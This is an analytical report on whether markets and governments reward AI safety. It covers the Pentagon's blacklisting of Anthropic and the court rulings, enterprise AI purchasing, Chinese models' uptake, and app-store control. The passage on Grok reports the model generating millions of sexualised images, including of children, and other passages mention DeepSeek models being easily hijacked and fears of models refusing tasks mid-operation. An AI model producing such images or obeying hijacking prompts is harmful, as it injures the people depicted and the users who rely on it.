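The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not at first treat those terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

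That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its own limits with a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law offered little protection against surveillance, because existing law was not written to address what AI made possible.

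On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the any-lawful-use term into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

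Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump used social media to announce his ban, which gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the Treasury removed it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

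Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under Section 3252, which applies only to the Pentagon, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the government used against DeepSeek four months later.

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that, within the limits set by law, commanders and the officials they answer to should decide what the military does. On this view, a supplier whose contract forbids some lawful operations has sought what Michael called "an operational veto" over them.

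The Pentagon also needs to know that a tool will work when it is wanted. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to plan an operation that depended on such a call. Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and the government later cited prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. In court, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

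Anthropic had answers to most of this. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the company had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. In his public statement, he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic declined to supply its product for two purposes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

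Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may buy a different model, and its argument about authority is a good reason to do so. But that argument is a poor reason for Hegseth's order, which stopped even a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its payroll office.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin decided the case without a trial, because the facts that mattered were not in dispute. She found the evidence of risk very thin. The government's whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment.

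The memo was also wrong about the technology. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account. Instead, it raised the possibility that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not doing that.

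Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way. The government replied that it had objected to Anthropic's terms, not its opinions, and that it would have stopped negotiating if speech had been the problem. Lin concluded instead that officials might have made a quiet deal after punishing the company publicly.

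On due process, she found that the government had imposed the measures without first telling Anthropic their factual basis or letting it respond. Given the chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

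The ruling voids the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and it stops agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his powers. As MeriTalk noted, she also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The appeals court's ruling

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's other designation, under the 2018 Act, directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war.

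On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 Act covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words implied bad intent. The majority gave them neutral dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as control and "deny" as decline to allow. Under that reading, the designation depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

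The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and accepted the Pentagon's worry about availability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model. However, a model could still refuse a task because of its training, without any remote access.

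Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that under the majority's decision, any contractor able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a supply chain risk.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, although the judges disagree about the government's motives. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies can buy it.

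Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California the government had already appealed against Lin's temporary March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government was expected to appeal against the August ruling too (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

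### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon's own contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients. Most of the threatened loss would therefore have come from customers other than the Pentagon. Hegseth tried to control the spending of every company that sells to the military, whereas a government buyer normally controls only its own.

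Some customers reacted before Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic's actual losses are harder to establish. In September Reuters reported that the company said the designation had already cost it billions, but the figure in Lin's order was a forecast of losses if the measures took full effect. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these little weight because her order had protected the company by then. The growth shows that Anthropic could prosper during the dispute with a court's help, but not how it would have done without the order.

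The September ruling may revive customers' doubts. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might stop using them even for work the ruling does not affect, to avoid keeping the two kinds of work separate.

### What rival developers agreed to

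ABC News reported that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. xAI had already accepted the any-lawful-use term, and by May the Pentagon had seven other suppliers on similar terms, including OpenAI and Google.

OpenAI may have kept some protections. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safety layer works.

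A challenger would reasonably conclude from this that it can lose Pentagon contracts by limiting military use. The exclusion was based on Anthropic's conduct rather than its nationality, but the conduct Hegseth demanded was the removal of safety limits. Even agreeing to remove them might not have been enough. The government later argued in court that it would have feared tampering whatever the contract said, which Lin took as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

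If Lin is right that the government was punishing criticism, another developer could perhaps refuse the same terms safely if it did so privately. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon can exclude a developer for the refusal itself. Either way, the public learns less about what developers think their models should not do. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a brief supporting Anthropic that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

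A developer's bargaining power also depends on how much the government wants its model. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology. A challenger whose model is no better than several others could not expect such an exception. It has more to gain from accepting the Pentagon's terms and less power to negotiate them.

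### Limits on use and the safety of the model

Anthropic's two restrictions limited what a customer could do, which is different from the work that makes a model safe. A developer can do either without the other. It could forbid autonomous weapons in its contracts and release a model that it had barely tested, or it could accept every lawful use and still test its model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, train it to resist hijacking and publish the results.

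Lin's order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and makes users agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring can record risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy or of seeing directly whether the Pentagon follows it.

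A contract term allowing any lawful use removes the developer's promised limits on use, but does not by itself require the developer to test less or retrain its model. The Pentagon's preference for suppliers without such limits therefore did not directly reward careless testing. xAI's weak safety record is separate from its acceptance of the term, and OpenAI and Google accepted similar terms with different safety records.

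The separation is not complete, though, because Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds. He thought Claude would make fatal mistakes. If he was right, a customer who ignored the limit would risk the kind of malfunction that safety work is meant to prevent. A developer that knows its model is unreliable at a task can keep improving it, but until that works, the only protection it can offer is to tell customers not to use the model for that task.

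The government's arguments could also discourage safety training. By the summer, the government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly change a future version of Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Developers make judgements of that kind whenever they train a model to refuse harmful requests. A supplier could answer the charge of secrecy by disclosing every such change and letting the Pentagon test it. But the D.C. Circuit's reading does not require bad intent, and a supplier that wants to keep the Pentagon's business has a reason to train its model to refuse less.

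## What companies ask for when they buy AI models

The Pentagon's AI contracts are small compared with what private companies spend. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the size of the market a year before. These buyers check their suppliers mostly for weak security, careless handling of data and legal risk. The standard checks rarely cover whether a developer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. Capability and price seem to determine most purchases.

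### From the questionnaire to the approval

A company buying an AI model usually begins by sending the supplier a security questionnaire. One common form, from an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, has 261 questions about matters such as encryption, backups and staff access to data. In 2025 the alliance published a further set of controls for AI, which cover risks such as poisoned training data and theft of the model. The answers can expose a careless supplier, although the supplier fills in the form itself.

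TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026) recommends that companies considering Chinese models ask which models a product runs, where company data goes, who operates the servers, which law governs the provider and how hard the model would be to replace. A supplier could answer all five questions well without having tested its model, but the article separately advises security teams to test how models behave, especially agents that can change code or move through internal data.

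The team then asks for certificates. In the US this is usually a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls on security and, if the supplier chooses, on privacy and a few other matters. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. It might show that former employees could still log in, but the accountant does not test what the model will help people do. xAI says it complies with SOC 2, which it could do even if Grok had the faults that GSA's staff reported.

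ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, comes closer to addressing safety. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on individuals and society, and to act on the results. Auditors certify how the company manages those risks, not the model itself. The standard doesn't prescribe a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or set a score that a model has to reach. A conscientious developer would run such tests as part of its risk assessment, but a company might be certified without them.

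Buyers who want to ask about severe dangers can base their questions on existing guidance and standards. Voluntary guidance published in 2024 by NIST, the US standards agency, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among twelve risks of generative AI. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents launched in 2025, includes requirements on catastrophic misuse. A company could also ask the developer for its safety framework, the results of its dangerous-capability tests and any findings that the model deceives its users, though the usual purchasing process doesn't require this.

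The contract's data terms cover whether the supplier may train on the company's emails, where it stores them and for how long. Anthropic may have lost sales at this step because of its 30-day retention rule for Fable, which the company said was for safety. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the American corporate card company Ramp, blamed Fable 5's disappointing uptake on its price and data-retention requirements, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*.

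The contract may also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's legal costs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer one for copyright claims over what their models produce. Microsoft's applies only if customers keep the built-in safety filters on, which gives them a small reason to do so. But a copyright indemnity does not help someone harmed by another user of the same model. A company that downloads DeepSeek's R1 gets no indemnity, because the licence disclaims every warranty.

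A trial can reveal faults that a questionnaire would miss. The delivery company might run 1,000 old emails through the model and read the replies. If it finds no serious failures, it can be about 95% confident that the model fails seriously less than 0.3% of the time (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). At 100,000 emails a month, that could still mean up to 300 serious failures. The company is also testing only its own use of the model, so it doesn't learn whether a criminal could get the same model to write malware.

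Finally, the company's lawyers, security staff and finance department approve the purchase. They could read the developer's system card before doing so. VentureBeat argues that a longer card makes their discussions easier, and contrasts Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5.

Developers' attack test results are hard to compare when the tests allow different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded when they had up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A buyer who compared that 87% with another developer's 1% for a single attempt could reject a model that was no weaker, only because its developer had allowed more attempts.

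### What buyers say they want

The best survey evidence that buyers consider safety is two years old. In 2024 Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. Willison (2024) quotes its finding that organisations moving to a new language model most commonly cited "security and safety considerations" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

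That wording combines two concerns. A respondent who worried only about leaked customer records would have chosen the same answer as one who worried about biological weapons, and the first worry is much more common in a technology department. The ranking is also uncertain, because even if all 600 people had answered, the margin of error on 46% would be about four percentage points, at least as large as the gap between that answer and performance. The margin would be larger if only those who had changed models answered.

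A year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders at large companies and start-ups and concluded that performance drove their decisions. They kept paying for the newest models even when older ones became ten times cheaper. In the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had not changed models. Only 11% had changed supplier, and a developer has less to fear from unhappy customers if so few of them leave.

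The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that over a third of the companies preferred closed models, citing the pace of improvement, a shortage of in-house expertise and data security. Trust in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had risen. But trust can mean confidence that a supplier will keep data private or give accurate answers, and the executives named accuracy and explainability among the reasons newer reasoning models had sped up adoption.

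The same survey found that 65% of companies preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, partly because buying from them was simpler. A company that adds an AI assistant to its existing office software may barely examine the underlying model.

All of these respondents were describing their own motives, and claiming to value safety in a survey is easy. Their spending is better evidence of what they valued.

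### Who gets the money

Estimates of market share vary widely. The main ones are below, with dashes for omitted figures. The forecast comes from executives surveyed by a16z, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The October 2026 figures are from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Source and date | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
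|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of use | 32% | 25% | 20% | – |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Share of spending | 40% | 27% | 21% | – |
| a16z, January 2026 | Share of large companies' spending | – | about 56% | – | – |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | Share of large companies' spending | 18% | 53% | 18% | – |
| Ramp, October 2026 | Share of businesses paying the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | 6.3% |

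Menlo's survey ranked Anthropic first, and a16z's ranked OpenAI first. Each investor owns part of the company its survey ranked first, but different samples could explain the results without bias. Menlo's mid-2025 sample included start-ups, while a16z surveyed only large companies and so left out the AI coding start-ups that buy much of Claude's output.

Ramp's figures come from payments by more than 70,000 American companies, so they do not depend on survey answers. However, technology firms are over-represented, and many of the largest companies use other payment systems. The Decoder also notes that Ramp counts the companies that pay a developer, not how much they spend, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

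xAI's progress is the most interesting for a test of market discipline. In October 2026 the share of Ramp's customers paying the company, now called SpaceXAI, rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, the fastest growth of any developer. The government's internal warnings about Grok had been public for eight months. Kharazian attributes the growth to a strong coding product and a popular agent, and thinks SpaceXAI could rise the way Anthropic did. Sales might have grown even faster without the warnings, but there is no sign that business customers left because of them.

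After the Democrats won the November elections, the company's shares fell because of Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. Kharazian thought investors had overreacted and saw no evidence that business customers would leave.

### Did safety win Anthropic its customers?

Anthropic's rise is the strongest example for those who believe that businesses pay for safety. A rival explanation is that Claude became the best model for writing software. The two explanations can be tested by looking at when Anthropic gained customers and what they used Claude for.

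The timing of Anthropic's growth suggests that businesses chose it for its models' coding ability more than for its reputation for safety. Anthropic presented itself as the safety-minded developer from its founding in 2021 and published its scaling policy in September 2023, but it had only 12% of the business market at the end of that year. Menlo dates the company's momentum from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and credits later gains to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. The passage that Willison quotes, which contains the 46% figure for security and safety, also mentions companies that switched from GPT-4 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become the state of the art. According to VentureBeat (2026), the share of businesses paying Anthropic quadrupled in the year to April 2026. The company's reputation for safety changed much less in that time.

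The pattern of use also suggests that companies choose models more for capability than for safety. In Menlo's December 2025 figures, Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI had 21%, a ratio of about 2.6 to one, compared with 1.5 to one across all uses. The executives in a16z's survey also put Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis, and cited its rapid gains in capability. OpenAI led in customer support, where bad answers reach the public directly and a cautious buyer would have most reason to pay for safety. Coding also accounts for most of the spending. Kharazian found that engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

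Some customers chose Claude partly for how it behaves. VentureBeat reports that GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, found in an evaluation that Claude stood out for its ability to reduce "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". Safety also overlaps with coding ability. A coding agent may have access to a company's files and servers, so one that ignores instructions or hides its mistakes is both unsafe and bad at programming. Anthropic's safety research may therefore have helped it build a better coding agent.

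Coding performance still explains most of the rise. Where safety contributed, customers were probably paying for the part of it that improved their own work.

### Company bans on DeepSeek

Companies began blocking DeepSeek's chatbot in the same week as the first governments did. Bloomberg reported on 30 January 2025 that hundreds of companies had blocked it. Armis, a security company, said about 70% of its customers had asked for blocks, and Netskope, a competitor, said 52% of its customers had blocked the site entirely. Companies that pay for security services are probably more cautious than most. Armis said the companies' main worry was that data could leak to the Chinese government.

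Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. He cited the storage of data in China and the influence of Chinese propaganda on the app's answers. Yet Microsoft had tested DeepSeek's R1 model and was offering it to cloud customers. Microsoft objected to the service DeepSeek ran, which it could avoid by running the model itself.

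Other businesses seem to have made the same distinction. Menlo found in mid-2025 that companies were reluctant to send data to Chinese developers' servers, and that DeepSeek accounted for only 1% of business use. But one respondent tried DeepSeek and Llama and gave them up because they "couldn't keep up with the performance" of closed models. That complaint was a reason to wait for a better DeepSeek model, which came out the following year.

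### Chinese models on American servers

Reports of how many American companies use Chinese models differ by a factor of ten. The high figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use hundreds of models through one account. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. The share has exceeded 30% every week since 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%.

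CNBC published those figures in early July. Later that month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed the 60% figure in its headline to Bloomberg. It also cited the financial website GuruFocus, which put the share at 63% in the first week of July. A rise from 46% to 63% in so short a time would be remarkable, so the outlets may have counted different companies or models.

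In the newest figures, for the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six Chinese models among the top nine handled 111 trillion of them, or 53% of the total, and one DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion. These figures cover customers worldwide, so the Chinese models' share of American companies' usage may be higher or lower.

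Ramp's figures are much lower. They measure the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for any model-serving platform, a service such as OpenRouter that runs or connects to many developers' models. That share was 4.5% in January 2026 and 5.8% in June (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*). It reached 6.1% in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4% in the following update (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

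Both sets of figures can be right because they have different denominators. If 61 of 1,000 businesses that buy AI used OpenRouter, and those 61 sent half of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, Ramp would report 6.1% and OpenRouter would report 50%. Neither figure would measure the share of all American business use that goes to Chinese models, which could be well below both if the 61 businesses bought most of their AI elsewhere.

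Businesses that use model-serving platforms probably also buy a lot of AI elsewhere. Ramp found that 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. Their median AI spending in June was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for the typical AI-buying business. They have mostly added cheaper models for some tasks rather than replaced the American ones.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that its revenue in July 2026 was running at $140 million a year. OpenRouter passes most of what customers pay on to the companies that run the models, so its revenue understates how much customers spend through it. Even if it kept only 5% of their payments, customers would be spending $2.8 billion a year, less than 2% of Menlo's $177 billion. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data exclude traffic through developers' own services,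 the large cloud platforms and companies' own computers.

Ramp's measure of Chinese model use wrongly includes businesses that use a model-serving platform only for American models, and it leaves out those that download a Chinese model and run it themselves or buy a product that contains one.

The second group may be growing quickly. Cursor, a coding start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters based its Thomson-1 model on Alibaba's Qwen and used it for document-review work that Claude had done. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. A law firm that buys Thomson Reuters' or Harvey's product could use a Chinese model every day without appearing in Ramp's or OpenRouter's figures.

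Token counts also overstate how much customers spend on open-weight models. Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs a service that routes requests to AI models. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, processed 11% of the service's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, but received less than 4% of June's spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Anthropic received 61%. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens and received 14% of the spending. Customers were therefore paying about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones in August.

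OpenRouter's customers also pay more for difficult work. 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% in OpenRouter's ranking of spending on coding, compared with 10.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model.

### Why companies switched

The companies that have explained their use of Chinese models mostly cite cost. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes an AI assistant, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek's V4, which its chief executive described as ten times cheaper, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. He called the switch "a very, very simple business decision". Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, also said it was switching to save money (Fortune, 2026). DoorDash's technology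 chief said a Moonshot model was better and cheaper (Sataua, 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*).

Some well-known examples of companies using Chinese AI models are weaker than they sound. Airbnb told CNBC that it relied mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited" (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*). News reports often include the company as an example, and its chief executive has praised Qwen, a Chinese model, as "fast and cheap".

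Lindy used an American provider to keep its data in the US, and Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many others do the same. Using an American provider addresses the objection behind most company bans, but it doesn't change the model. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack and readily answered malicious requests even when run on CAISI's own American servers.

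Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Sataua that start-ups adopting cheap Chinese models were overlooking "critical vulnerabilities in model integrity". Antani's company sells security testing, but his warning is consistent with CAISI's results for DeepSeek's 2025 models. Newer models may be better or worse, so a buyer would have to test them or find someone who had.

### What it costs to refuse the cheaper model

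A buyer who cares about safety has to decide how much to pay for it. The table shows what five models would cost a company that sends 1 billion tokens a month and receives 200 million in reply. The GLM figure uses Z.ai's August 2026 price, as reported by Nolan, and the others use June list prices from TechRepublic.

| Model | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens received | Yearly cost |
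|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $132,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $72,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | $7,308 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $2,352 |

Suppose that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do the job equally well, and that the buyer considers Claude safer. Choosing Claude costs an extra $64,692 a year. For a buyer who looks only at its own expected costs, that is worth paying if:

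(q_weak − q_safe) × L > $64,692

Here q_weak and q_safe are the yearly chances of a serious incident with each model, and L is what an incident would cost the buyer. If L is $1 million, the buyer should refuse the cheaper model only if it raises the chance of an incident by at least 6.5 percentage points. If L is $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.65 points.

When an incident would also harm outsiders, the model that saves the buyer money can be the worse choice overall. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage, of which the buyer pays only $1 million, and choosing DeepSeek, the cheaper model, raises the yearly risk of an incident by two percentage points. The buyer's expected loss rises by $20,000, which is less than it saves on the model. Total expected damage rises by $200,000, about $135,000 more than that saving.

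The example leaves out costs that could change the answer. TechRepublic mentions engineering, hosting, monitoring and compliance reviews. One model may also need more tokens than another for the same task, and an American host may charge more than DeepSeek does. Prices also keep falling: Kharazian reported in November that the average price of a million tokens had dropped 21% in a month. If both models' prices halved, the extra cost of choosing Claude would halve too, and the buyer could afford to be more cautious.

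The businesses that spend the most on AI have the most to gain from cheaper models. The median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, so a 90% saving like Lindy's would be worth about $176 per employee a year. A typical business in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee that month, and the same saving would be worth about $110,000 per employee a year. That top 1% provides 80% of the money that businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so these customers also have the most power to demand safer models.

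Businesses have already declined to pay extra for capability, which they can judge far more easily than safety. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Ramp called it the best-performing model on the market, but it cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic.

Researchers can estimate how much people value each feature of a product with a choice-based conjoint study, in which people choose between hypothetical products with different features and prices. König, Wurster and Siewert used this method in 2022 and found that consumers would pay more for AI that could explain its decisions but not for AI that used less energy. Neither is a safety feature, and companies may choose differently from consumers. But a model's refusal to help with a weapon is like lower energy use in that it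 mainly helps people other than the buyer, whereas an explanation helps the buyer. A similar experiment with business buyers could vary whether a model had passed an independent test for dangerous capabilities.

A company could buy the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro and spend some of the $64,692 on filters, monitoring and tests, which might make its product as safe for its customers as one built on Claude. But DeepSeek would keep the company's business and have no new reason to improve the model that everyone else downloads.

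## App stores and cloud platforms

An app store or cloud platform can cut a developer off from millions of customers at once, without going to court. In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI that it might remove Grok from the App Store because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI changed the app until Apple accepted it. Apple and Google have had much less success policing smaller apps that digitally undress people in photographs. DeepSeek's app left some countries' stores because of privacy law, but the large cloud platforms still host its models, with varying safeguards.

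Apple reviews every iPhone app and update before it appears in the App Store. In most countries iPhone owners have no other ordinary way to install apps, although the European Union has made Apple allow rival stores. Google reviews the apps on Google Play but lets Android users install software from elsewhere. Both companies can reject an update or remove an app from their store in one country or in every country. Developers accept the store's rules when they join, so Apple and Google can act without first proving a case in court.

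Removal from an app store is still a limited penalty, because people can usually reach the same chatbot through its website, and an app already on a phone may keep working. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that this happened with several apps the stores had taken down. The developer mainly loses new users and an easy way to collect subscriptions.

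### How many images Grok made

In December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images with Grok. Someone could ask Grok's account on X to put the woman in a photograph into a bikini, and it would post the altered picture publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8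 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from that period, of which 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. Its estimate is higher mostly because it included men and children as well as women. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

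CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate shows how many of the people were real and had not consented, since some users presumably edited pictures of themselves or of invented people. Even a small fraction of three million would be a very large number of victims in eleven days.

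### Apple's private warning

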